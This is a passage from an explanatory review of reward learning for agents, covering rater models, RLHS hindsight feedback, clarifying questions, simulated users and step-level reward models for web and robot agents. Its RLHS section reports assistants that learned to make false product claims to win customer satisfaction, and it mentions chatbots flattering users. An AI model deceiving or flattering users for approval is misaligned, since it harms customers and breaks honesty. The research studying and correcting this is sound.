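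The second approach was to teach people to calculate regret or partial return themselves, with practice and feedback. With ten people per group, this also moved their choices significantly towards the model they were taught. Reward models learned from the regret-trained group produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group. Training in partial return didn't have this effect, even though people followed the instructions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this is because the partial-return model can't determine the right reward from such comparisons.

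Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then taught people with the van game and tested them on a different one, in which a spaceship had to reach the Earth. Training in partial return still made people's choices more short-sighted in the new game. Training in regret had no significant effect on how well the regret model predicted their choices. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules was too tiring, and people in that group did report more trouble concentrating and following the method. The regret model also already predicted the control group's choices fairly well, which left less room for improvement. The reward models learned from the regret-trained group still led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those from the control group, although the researchers judged this by eye from performance curves, without a significance test.

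The third method changed only the question people were asked. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" made people significantly more short-sighted. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but the change was not significant. Each group had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

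Another experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random exit, so a good decision could have a bad result. For example, entering a tunnel could be the right choice even if the van came out on top of a sheep. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. But when people were asked which path they would "prefer to start with", their choices moved significantly towards the regret model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had meant this question to make people consider the van's final position as well as the points it had earned. That standard differs slightly from regret because it depends partly on luck.

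For a task like the Playhouse, the wording of the instructions could therefore affect whether raters approve of a detour. Asking raters which position they would rather continue from draws their attention to what the agent can do next, and they can answer without calculating anything. But a rater who hasn't noticed the box in front of the shelf may still prefer to continue with the duck in the gripper.

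## Experiments with language models: feedback before and after the outcome is known

If raters can't reliably foresee what a step leads to, designers could show them the outcome before they score the step. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) by training chat assistants on feedback given before or after the outcome was known. A language model simulated the outcomes, and a language model also played the rater in training. Two other groups have used simulated futures to teach assistants to ask clarifying questions, which are closer to a necessary detour because they delay the answer.

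### A shop assistant with hidden information

In the main setting, a chatbot works for an online shop that offers three products of the same type, such as televisions. The chatbot has a table with each one's price and eight features. The customer can't see the features, and in some versions of the task can't see the prices either. The customer has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wants the cheapest option that meets it. After talking to the chatbot, the customer buys one of the three or nothing.

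The table marks each feature as favourable, unfavourable or "not specified", so an honest chatbot sometimes has to say it doesn't know. Liang and colleagues built two more settings in the same way. In one, the chatbot recommends restaurants to someone who may want fresh pasta or live music. In the other, it advises someone choosing an online course, who may need a certificate or personal mentoring.

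The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and also simulated the outcomes. For each comparison, the simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two shops and chose the more satisfactory service. In the immediate feedback setting, it based this choice only on the conversations. In the other setting, which Liang and colleagues call *partial hindsight*, it first learned whether the item it had bought met its requirement. They collected 10,000 training comparisons in each setting, plus 1,000 for validation.

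They then measured the customer's *true utility* on a scale from −1 to 1:

- A customer who buys nothing gets 0.
- A customer whose purchase doesn't meet the requirement gets −1.
- A customer whose purchase does meet it gets the lowest price at which the shop offered a suitable item, divided by the price paid. Someone who pays $1,860 when a suitable television was available for $1,438 gets 0.77.

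### Satisfied customers with bad purchases

Liang and colleagues trained the assistants with two algorithms. *PPO*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used a reward model fitted to the comparisons. *DPO* adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons and needs no reward model. These are the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
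|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Only a failed purchase counts as negative, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. They were still almost perfectly satisfied. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television, but none of the three on offer was 8K. The assistant trained on immediate feedback falsely said that two of them were, while the one trained with hindsight said that none were.

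With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. The fall was significantly larger with PPO than with DPO. With PPO, the assistant keeps producing new replies and learns from the reward model's scores for them, so it has more chances to find replies that the reward model scores too highly.

When no option met the requirement, the best possible true utility was 0, so 0.18 is not as low as it may look. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern with Llama-3-8B. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, and hindsight raised true utility substantially.

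The effect extended to tasks outside the shop. On a test of whether models make things up, Llama-3-8B's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training in the shop, but fell to 0.43 after training on immediate feedback instead.

### The study with people

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online to try the two finished assistants, both based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. They assigned 20 people to each of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used the assistant trained on immediate feedback and ten used the one trained with hindsight.

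Each participant received a requirement and could ask about the feature or the price. The program showed replies that the assistant had generated in advance. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the item or return it. The regret rate measures how often buyers regretted the purchase.

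| Assistant trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed between the two assistants, so a designer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one. The differences in the second rating, true utility and regret were all highly significant. But the study used only ten scenarios, and everyone in a group who asked the same question in a scenario presumably saw the same reply. The study is therefore stronger evidence about those replies than about the two training methods in general. The requirements were also invented for the participants, who spent about five minutes on the task and did not get a television to use afterwards.

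Llama-3.1-70B provided the training feedback, and people evaluated only the finished assistants. To check how well the model's judgements matched people's, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten other scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's in 95 per cent of cases. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority three times in four would still have about a 6 per cent chance of matching all ten.

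### Why an inaccurate simulation can still help

Liang and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two ways to estimate how good a conversation was for the customer. Let s be the relevant facts about the world, such as whether the television has 8K resolution, and let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. EU(s, z) is the utility to be expected if the facts are s and the customer acts on z. The two estimates average this quantity over different beliefs about the facts:

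$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

The *foresight value* uses the customer's own belief, b, which the assistant has just influenced, while the *hindsight value* uses P, which comes from a *world model*, a program that predicts what happens next. Designers can leave the conversation out of the world model's input, so that nothing the assistant says changes the model's prediction about the television.

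Suppose the table doesn't specify a television's resolution, and 30 per cent of such televisions have 8K. If the assistant claims that the television has 8K, the customer becomes 95 per cent sure that it does and buys it, with a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the assistant admits that it doesn't know, the customer leaves without buying, with a foresight value of 0. Immediate feedback therefore favours the unsupported claim.

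With an accurate world model, the hindsight value of the purchase is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If the world model wrongly puts the chance of 8K at 40 per cent, the value is −0.2. The honest assistant wins in both cases. A more convincing lie would bring the foresight value closer to 1, but it wouldn't change the world model's estimate of 40 per cent.

Liang and colleagues tested this by having the assistant's own model, Llama-2-7B, simulate the outcomes. It was less accurate than Llama-3.1-70B, but PPO training with its simulations still produced a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 using the larger simulator and −0.71 using immediate feedback.

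Errors in the simulation can still do harm. If the world model put the chance of 8K at 60 per cent, the false claim would get the higher rating even with hindsight. The assistant could also learn to steer customers towards products that the world model overrates. If the world model failed to predict that the robot would pick the duck up again, raters would see a duck on the floor and give a low rating, as before. Keeping the simulation independent of the conversation protects against persuasion, but the simulation still has to include the benefit of a detour.

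It also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues proved that if raters see N steps of consequences, the difference between two policies over those steps is close to their true difference over an unlimited future. The error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for a step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards from 0 to 1, the limit on the error is 9 for N = 0, 3.1 for N = 10 and 0.4 for N = 30, on a scale where the largest possible total is 10.

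Hindsight about the purchase also leaves out what would have happened if the customer had bought something else. In one failure Liang and colleagues describe, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model had them, although the $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, learned that it met the requirement and had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested *oracle hindsight*, in which the simulated customer receives all the outcome information, and this made satisfaction match true utility.

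### A short-sighted rater or a misleading assistant

The shop experiment combines two failures. The rater can't foresee the outcome, and the assistant learns to distort the rater's prediction of it. DeepMind's 2022 concern was only about the first failure, which can happen even if the agent misleads nobody.

The theory in *RLHS* models the rater in two ways. In the proof about N steps, ordinary RLHF is the case N = 0, where the rater ignores everything that happens after the conversation. In the definition of foresight value, the rater looks ahead, but from beliefs that the assistant has influenced. An earlier abstract of *RLHS* attributed the deception to short-sighted feedback "by itself". The version published in July 2026 attributes it instead to predictions that the assistant's output can influence.

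The results fit the second explanation better. The customer in the shop already knows that what matters is whether the television has 8K resolution. But they don't have the feature table, and their only source for it is a chatbot that is rewarded more for giving them good news. In the study with people, immediate ratings of the hindsight-trained assistant correlated significantly with true utility, while those of the other assistant did not. People therefore judged their purchases more accurately when the assistant had not learned to mislead them.

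The first failure still has to happen first, because training would have had nothing to reinforce if the simulated customers had been able to recognise false claims from the start. The honest reply partly resembles a detour, because telling a customer that no television meets their requirement disappoints them now and saves them from a bad purchase. But the customers lack information that the shop could supply by showing them the table, whereas a Playhouse rater could see the box and the duck and still misjudge the step.

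*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes a design that makes it easier to study the first failure separately. Some of its simulated users already have short-sighted preferences with harmful long-term consequences, so the assistant doesn't have to mislead them into being short-sighted. The other users' feedback roughly matches the true reward. But the short-sighted users approve of things that will harm them, whereas the 2022 concern was about raters who reject a step that will help.

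### Clarifying questions as detours

Clarifying questions are a better test of that case. Someone who asks an assistant who the highest-paid football player is may mean soccer or American football. A direct answer looks complete but may be about the wrong sport. Asking which sport they mean delays the answer by one turn but leads to the right one. DeepMind told its Playhouse raters to credit such questions, but people who compare language model replies usually see only the conversation so far and the next reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this leads raters to prefer an answer that assumes one meaning over a useful question.

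They instead judged a clarifying question by the answer it led to. For each query, they had several answers that human annotators considered correct, and they simulated a different user for each one, who meant the query that way. The simulated user replied to the clarifying question, and the assistant then answered. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. If answering directly scored equally well, they preferred the direct answer, because asking a question delays the user.

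The test used 1,960 real search queries, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. In the main comparison, every assistant always asked a question first. The first group of assistants had only learned from examples of clarifying questions. The second had further training on the scores of Starling, a reward model fitted to 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The third had further training on whether users got the right answer in the end. The scores are F1 values from 0 to 100, which combine how many of the expected answers an assistant found with how many of its own answers were right:

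| Base model | Examples only | Judged on the question alone | Judged on the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Assistants that always answered directly scored between 21 and 25, so judging questions by the answers they led to helped with all three models, while the single-reply scores gave a clear improvement only with Llama 2. The comparison shows that single-reply scores are a poor way to choose between questions. It doesn't show whether they would stop an assistant from asking, as one would expect from the 2022 concern, because all the assistants in the table had to ask.

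Zhang and colleagues also trained assistants that could choose whether to ask. After training on later answers, the Llama 2 version asked about 56 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, and its F1 score rose from 21.3 to 24.3. They did not train a matching version on single-reply scores. The assistant was not very good at deciding when to ask. Its choices matched people's labels of which queries were ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for asking equally often at random, and its F1 score was only 0.9 points higher than with random choices.

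### Rewards from simulated later turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this to longer conversations. To score a reply, they had one language model play the user and continue the conversation with the assistant for a few turns. The score, or *multiturn-aware reward*, is the average quality of the resulting conversations:

$$MR(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(\text{history} + m + \text{future})\big]$$

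Here m is the reply, and R\* is the sum of the quality of the final result, a penalty for making the user read and write too much, and another language model's rating of the interaction. The reward for a reply therefore includes an estimate of what the reply leads to, much like the approval in MONA, but this estimate comes from a simulated outcome instead of an overseer's judgement.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of task. In each, the simulated user had a goal that the assistant had to find out about through conversation. They compared the result with the original model and with the same model under instructions to ask questions. The last column gives the version that learned from new conversations with DPO:

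| Task | Original model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an article (similarity to the target text) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming (share of programs that pass the tests) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics (share of correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.5 per cent over the better baseline, or between 2 and 4 percentage points here. To test whether including future turns was responsible, they also trained assistants for the writing task on immediate rewards, one of which had the same ingredients as the full reward but no future turns. The assistants whose rewards included one to three future turns wrote better articles in more efficient conversations. This comparison is a cleaner test of the horizon than the table, because the training differs mainly in how many future turns the reward includes.

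In one example, a judge penalised a useful clarifying question. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A was a complete program that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Reply B asked what the user needed. A language model that judged only helpfulness preferred A because it looked more complete. Both replies scored 0 for code correctness, since A was wrong and B contained no program yet. With two or three simulated turns, B scored much higher because the user's answers led to a correct program.

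This example illustrates the second link of the 2022 argument, in which a local judge marks down a necessary step. But it is only one case, and the judge was a language model.

Rewarding a model for later benefits can also encourage it to ask too many clarifying questions. On a separate set of questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But it also asked for clarification on 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10 per cent.

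Wu and colleagues then had 201 people each write a document with one of the three assistants over at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. People rated the interaction every three turns, and CollabLLM's ratings rose over time while the original model's fell in later turns. People can therefore appreciate an assistant that asks questions once they have seen some of the benefit. But the study didn't include an assistant trained on immediate rewards, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the longer horizon. Some participants complained that CollabLLM made them repeat information they had already given.

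The simulated users in CollabLLM read the assistant's replies, so the rewards lack the independence that protects hindsight feedback in the shop experiment. The assistant could in principle learn to influence them. Each task has a reference solution, which limits this influence because flattering the user doesn't make the final program pass its tests.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

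All three projects used language models as the users during training. *CollabLLM* also relied on simulated users for most of its evaluation, and Zhang and colleagues used no live users. The projects depend on the simulation to different degrees. Zhang and colleagues checked results against answers from human annotators, and the simulated outcome in the shop was only whether a product met a requirement. *CollabLLM* needed the simulation to produce a plausible conversation several turns long.

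*SimulatorArena* (October 2025) noted that no benchmark systematically tested whether simulated users are good substitutes for people in evaluations. Two studies have since compared simulated users with people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) ran 165 tasks with 451 people and tested 31 simulators. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely became frustrated or expressed themselves ambiguously, so agents looked more successful than they were with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did.

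In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the retail tasks. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

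This matters particularly for clarifying questions. A cooperative simulated user answers every question patiently, so asking is nearly always worthwhile. A real user may be annoyed, give a vague answer or leave, and an assistant trained with patient simulated users would then ask too often. The gains that Zhang et al. and Wu et al. measured with simulated users may therefore be overestimates.

The bias could also have exaggerated the harm in the shop, if simulated customers believe a chatbot more readily than people do. But the human participants in Liang and colleagues' study were fooled too, and rated the misleading assistant well until they learned what they had bought.

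There is much less evidence from everyday tasks with real users. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed eight people for two weeks as they used commercial chatbots. The participants rated conversations straight away and again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on the advice, on average 44 hours later. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 conversations with both ratings and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the employer had repealed it.

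Trust was the only one of the five qualities tested that changed significantly, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.045). An email on a similar topic doesn't prove that anyone had seen the consequences of the advice. People may simply become more critical when asked twice, and one participant said that the repeated surveys had drawn their attention to how often the chatbot flattered them.

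## Step-by-step reward models in web, software and robot agents

An agent that operates a website or a robot arm may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, so many developers use a model to score the actions along the way. Such a model could penalise a necessary detour just as a short-sighted rater would. In the systems below, the scores come from later success, a language model, a simulator or the timing of a demonstration video, and people at most check or correct them. These systems are therefore only indirect evidence about human raters, but they show how easily step scores go wrong at detours and how designers respond.

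### Leaving a page to log in

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web agent that has to post a comment on a page but isn't logged in. It must go to the login page, log in and come back. The first click takes it away from the comment box, so a score that measured closeness to the right page would go down.

Process reward models for mathematics usually score each step by whether it is correct. Xi and colleagues argue that this doesn't suit web agents, because their actions have no clear-cut correctness and an agent can undo a poor click with the back button. They score a step by its *promise*, the probability that the agent will succeed after taking it. The change in promise from one step to the next is the step's *progress*:

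$$\text{progress}_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

Suppose the agent remembers to log in half of the time, posts the comment in 80 per cent of those cases, and always fails otherwise. Its chance of success is 40 per cent before it decides whether to log in and 80 per cent once it has opened the login page. Opening that page therefore counts as progress of 0.4, even though the comment box has disappeared from the screen.

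The same holds for any step the agent has to take now. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the step and q its chance of success afterwards. If every alternative fails, the chance of success beforehand is pq, and the step's advantage is q − pq = q(1 − p). This can't be negative, so a score that correctly predicts success never penalises such a step.

Nobody has to judge the steps, because the training program works backwards from the result of each run to estimate how promising the earlier steps were. If the agent never succeeds, q is 0 and the login click gets no credit. Any score that depends on final outcomes has this weakness.

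Small prediction errors can also make progress look like a setback. If the promise really rises from 0.40 to 0.45 but the model predicts 0.44 and then 0.42, each prediction is off by less than 0.05, yet the promise appears to fall. AgentPRM's loss function therefore penalises errors in the predicted change between neighbouring steps as well as errors in the promise itself.

Xi and colleagues used the reward model to guide a search. At each step, the agent proposed several actions for every run still being considered, and the search kept the actions with the highest scores. With Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and the widest search they tried, the agent succeeded at 76.0 per cent of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, compared with 54.5 per cent when the reward model captured only promise. The gap between the two reward models was 12 points in a game about crafting items from recipes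 and less than one point in a grid world.

Widening the search lowered the promise-only model's result in the shop from 59.0 to 54.5 per cent, perhaps because a wider search has more chances to pick an action that the model overrates. But these results are averages over whole benchmarks, so they don't show how AgentPRM scored steps like the login click.

Phone agents often meet such obstacles. vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) lists popup ads, CAPTCHAs and account problems among the conditions that simulated phones fail to reproduce, and the lab trains its agent on hundreds of real phones instead. An agent trained only on simulated screens without popups has no reason to learn that closing an ad can be part of ordering a taxi, and a reward model trained on the same screens would have no examples of it.

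vivo AI Lab also avoids treating every step in a failed run as bad. Its system looks for the cause of the failure, and a "Teacher" model can correct a single wrong step, with people as a fallback. The system can also narrow the original request until it matches the part that the agent completed correctly. The first verdict on a step thus comes from a model, and people see only some of the cases.

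### Scoring steps after the run has ended

A language model can also score steps directly. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether its scores improve when it sees what happened next. They used *decision models*, which answer a question with a choice or a probability instead of text. The main one was JEV, which TypeSafe AI announced in September 2026. They ran most of the tests in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores.

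Liu and colleagues first let the models choose the actions, and the models made much the same mistake that the 2022 concern attributes to raters. When asked to put a heated mug on a side table, they often put the mug there cold and left the task incomplete. JEV completed 71 per cent of tasks that involved two objects in either order, but only 15 per cent of tasks that required cleaning, heating or cooling something before putting it down.

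Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the agent stood at the destination with an object that still needed cleaning, heating or cooling. Given the full task, JEV assigned 64 per cent of its probability to putting the object down and 15 per cent to the necessary preparation. When they removed the destination from the instruction, leaving only a task such as heating a mug, the share for preparation rose to 78 per cent. The model could therefore identify the preparatory step, but given the full task it favoured putting the object down because that made visible progress. A general reminder to consider dependencies between requirements barely helped.

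They then used the same models to judge recorded runs under four conditions, varying what the judge saw and which question it answered. The judge saw either the run up to the action being judged (*prefix*) or the whole run (*hindsight*). It assessed either whether the task would succeed after the action (*value*) or whether the action helped to achieve the goal (*progress*).

One run shows what hindsight changes. The agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out again, heated it in the microwave and put it back. These are JEV's answers to the question about progress:

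| Action | Prefix | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The agent had to take the mug out for the task to succeed, even though this undid something that looked finished. Without hindsight, JEV scored this action lower than a pointless repeated look around the room, which scored 0.25 in the same run. With hindsight, the action's score more than doubled, but the mistake that made it necessary still scored higher, at 0.60.

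To train an agent, Liu and colleagues combined the scores with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that runs the same task several times and compares each result with the others in the group. GRPO alone gives every action in a run the same advantage. The new method adds half of the difference between the action's score and the group's average score:

$$A_{i,t} = A^{\text{outcome}}_{i,t} + 0.5\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s})$$

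Scores range from 0 to 1, so the added term is always between -0.5 and 0.5. In standard GRPO, if half the runs in a group succeed, each action in a successful run has an outcome advantage of about 1. A bad score for a detour then weakens the reinforcement but can't reverse it. If all the runs succeed or all of them fail, the outcome term is 0, and only the judge's score determines whether an action is reinforced. With a group average of 0.45, a score of 0.22 for taking the mug out would make that action less likely, and a score of 0.50 would make it slightly more likely.

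At that average, training would also reinforce putting the cold mug in the cabinet. An agent could in principle learn to make the mistake and then correct it, since it would receive credit for both. However, the trained agents showed no general tendency to waste time. With hindsight and the progress question, they finished 74.5 per cent of ALFWorld tasks within 20 actions, more than under any other condition.

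The agent in this comparison was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and JEV supplied all the step scores. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Step scores | ALFWorld, all tasks | Cool an object, then place it | Place two objects in either order | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (outcome only) | 72.8 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Prefix, value | 79.0 | 66.7 | 73.6 | 67.7 |
| Prefix, progress | 78.3 | 76.0 | 72.2 | 66.6 |
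| Hindsight, value | 69.3 | 69.3 | 48.6 | 68.3 |
| Hindsight, progress | 82.9 | 82.7 | 65.3 | 71.4 |

Hindsight worked best when JEV was asked about progress. When JEV was given the whole run and asked whether the task would succeed, it gave nearly the same answer for every action, because the ending already showed the outcome. Actions that completed a part of the task scored 0.63 on average, and actions that changed nothing scored 0.58. With the question about progress, the averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

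The benefit was largest where one action depended on another. Across the tasks in which the agent had to clean, heat or cool an object first, hindsight with the progress question led to 86.8 per cent success, 7 to 16 points more than with the other three kinds of score. For placing two objects in either order, scores without hindsight worked better. A judge can usually see at once that putting a pencil in the drawer is useful, but the reason for opening a microwave only becomes clear when the mug goes in.

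The outcome-only figures come from an earlier paper by other researchers, so the comparison among the four kinds of score is more reliable than the comparison with that baseline. The runs were also short, at most 30 actions. The result concerns a model's judgement, so although it makes it plausible that people would score detours better after watching a whole run, which the Playhouse raters could do, it doesn't measure how much better.

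### What a robot's progress score measures

Reward models for robots usually read video and estimate how much of a task the robot has completed. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods and explains why the same detour can get different scores. Suppose a robot has a poor grip on an object and pulls back to grasp it again. A score based on similarity to the finished scene may fall because the robot has moved away from that scene. A score learned from the timing of demonstrations may rise whether or not the movement was useful. Some models first list the remaining steps and can credit the retreat if it is on the list. But if the list is wrong, the score will rise smoothly as the robot carries out the wrong procedure.

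In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model, Robometer, on more than a million videos of robots and people. For expert demonstrations, they defined the correct progress at any moment as the share of the video that had passed. If the expert spends the first 10 seconds of a 40-second video moving a box out of the way, progress is 25 per cent when the box has moved. Every detour in a demonstration therefore counts as progress, without anyone having to understand its purpose.

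This rule doesn't work for failed attempts, in which time passes without the task getting closer to completion. For those, Robometer learned to predict which of two videos showed the task done better. The developers also played parts of successful videos backwards and labelled them with falling progress. In one test video, the predicted progress rose as the arm carried a marker towards a pen holder and dropped sharply when the marker fell. The score from another model, RoboReward, stayed high.

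That fall was a real setback, so Robometer correctly lowered the score. But a reversed video of a robot picking up a duck looks much like a robot putting one down. A model trained on many reversed clips might also lower its score when the robot puts the duck on the floor to free its gripper. Demonstrations in which experts put things aside would counteract this, so the effect would depend on how many the training data contained.

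Robometer's scores helped real robots to learn. In a single-stage task, success rose from 20 to 85 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for RoboReward. In a two-stage task, it rose from 20 to 70 per cent, while training with RoboReward brought no improvement. For the two-stage task, a vision-language model had divided the instruction into stages in advance, and the next stage began when Robometer predicted that the current one had succeeded. Dividing a task in this way can keep the reward model from penalising a necessary detour. If the first stage is to clear the space in front of the shelf, pushing the box aside is the goal of that stage. However, this requires the model that divides the task to anticipate the obstacle.

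In a separate experiment on recorded data, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues got the best results from Robometer with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest they tried. With frequent scores, an agent depends less on a distant reward, which helps when the scores are right. But as the duck calculations showed, a low discount factor also makes a wrongly penalised detour less worthwhile.

In *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used rules about actions, rather than timing, to measure progress. A vision-language model divides each training video into actions and records their effects on the task. An action that advances the task gets the full credit for its type, and an unfinished attempt temporarily gets half. An action that undoes an earlier achievement cancels that achievement's credit. Progress is the robot's remaining credit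 divided by the total for that part of the task.

Suppose gripping a cube earns 1 point and placing it on a stack earns 2. Progress is then one third after the grip and complete after the placement. If the robot knocks the cube off, progress returns to zero, but the robot can regain it by gripping and placing the cube again.

Under these rules, the same motion can count in different ways. Putting a duck on the floor may cancel the credit for picking it up, or it may earn credit as a step that frees the gripper. The labelling model has access to the whole video when it labels the motion. People then check when actions begin and end, but the rules determine the scores, so this system also provides little evidence of how people would score the step.

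Xu and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model called NimCritic and to build LOOM, a test of 300 long robot videos with hesitation, setbacks, recoveries and unfinished tasks. People checked the timing in every video. Over the whole test, NimCritic did better than all the outside models on each of four measures. Some of its lead may come from the fact that the same rules produced both its training labels and the test answers. LOOM can show whether a model withdraws credit after a setback and restores it after a recovery. How LOOM treats a necessary detour depends on whether the labelling model identified the step's purpose.

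### When scores follow the clock

Liang, Lin and colleagues also built a benchmark to find out whether reward models follow the task or merely how long the robot has been working on it. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. People went through the recordings frame by frame and marked completions, failed attempts and losses, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that can rise and fall. The researchers then checked whether each of 27 reward models moved in the same direction as the reference from one second to the next. These are some of the results for models that saw a single camera view:

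| Reward model | Share of rises it recognised | Share of falls it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 87% | 26% |
| VLAC-Cut | 92% | 27% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (4B) | 59% | 52% |
| RoboReward (4B) | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing pairs of images | 92% | 36% |

None of the 27 models reliably detected falls in task progress. Robo-Dopamine caught about half of them but missed many of the rises. The median model built for robots predicted a fall in a quarter of the cases where the task was advancing, so an agent trained on such scores would often lose reward for useful work. Models that write out the current stage before scoring made this error in about a third of those cases.

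Some errors run in the opposite direction from the one DeepMind's team feared. Liang, Lin and colleagues looked at attempts that included a setback or ended unfinished. For nearly two thirds of the models, the scores on most of these attempts matched the time elapsed more closely than the state of the task. A score that rises with time never penalises a detour, rewards a robot for standing still, and keeps rising after the robot has ruined its work. In one video, a robot that had to put books back knocked the shelf over after about 20 seconds, and only five of nine models lowered their score when it fell.

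Many researchers have tested reward models by measuring how closely the scores follow the order of the frames in successful videos. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that a clock gets a perfect result on this test, although it can't distinguish a full shelf from a toppled one. Robometer has a reported correlation of 0.94 on such a test, yet it recognised only about a quarter of the falls in the new benchmark.

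The language models were much better at detecting dropped objects than misplaced ones. A drop looks like a setback to anyone, but carefully putting an object in the wrong place looks like progress until someone checks the destination against the instruction. Similarly, a useful detour looks like a setback until someone considers what the task needs.

### Paying an agent to look around

An agent looking for a room in an unfamiliar building may need to turn round or retrace its steps just to gain information, though neither brings it closer to the room. In *ZeroVLN*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to follow written directions through simulated buildings and rewarded it for what it discovered as well as for approaching and reaching the goal. The simulator calculated all of these rewards, so no rater or language model had to judge a step.

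The reward for approaching the goal depends on the remaining walking distance d before and after a move, and on the distance D at the start:

$$r = \frac{D}{D + d_{\text{after}}} - \frac{D}{D + d_{\text{before}}}$$

If the agent starts 10 metres from the goal and steps back 2 metres to see round a corner, it loses about 0.045 points and regains them when it returns. Huang and colleagues add up a run's rewards without discounting and judge every decision in the run by that total. A temporary retreat therefore doesn't lower the total, as with any undiscounted reward based on changes in potential. Because d is the walking distance, going round a wall counts as an approach even if it increases the straight-line distance to the goal.

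Turning on the spot doesn't change the distance, so this reward alone gives an agent no reason to look around. Huang and colleagues therefore added a reward for each newly visible object that is relevant to the task. Each object counts once, and the reward stops after a fixed number of discoveries. Without those limits, an agent could earn reward by looking at the same door repeatedly.

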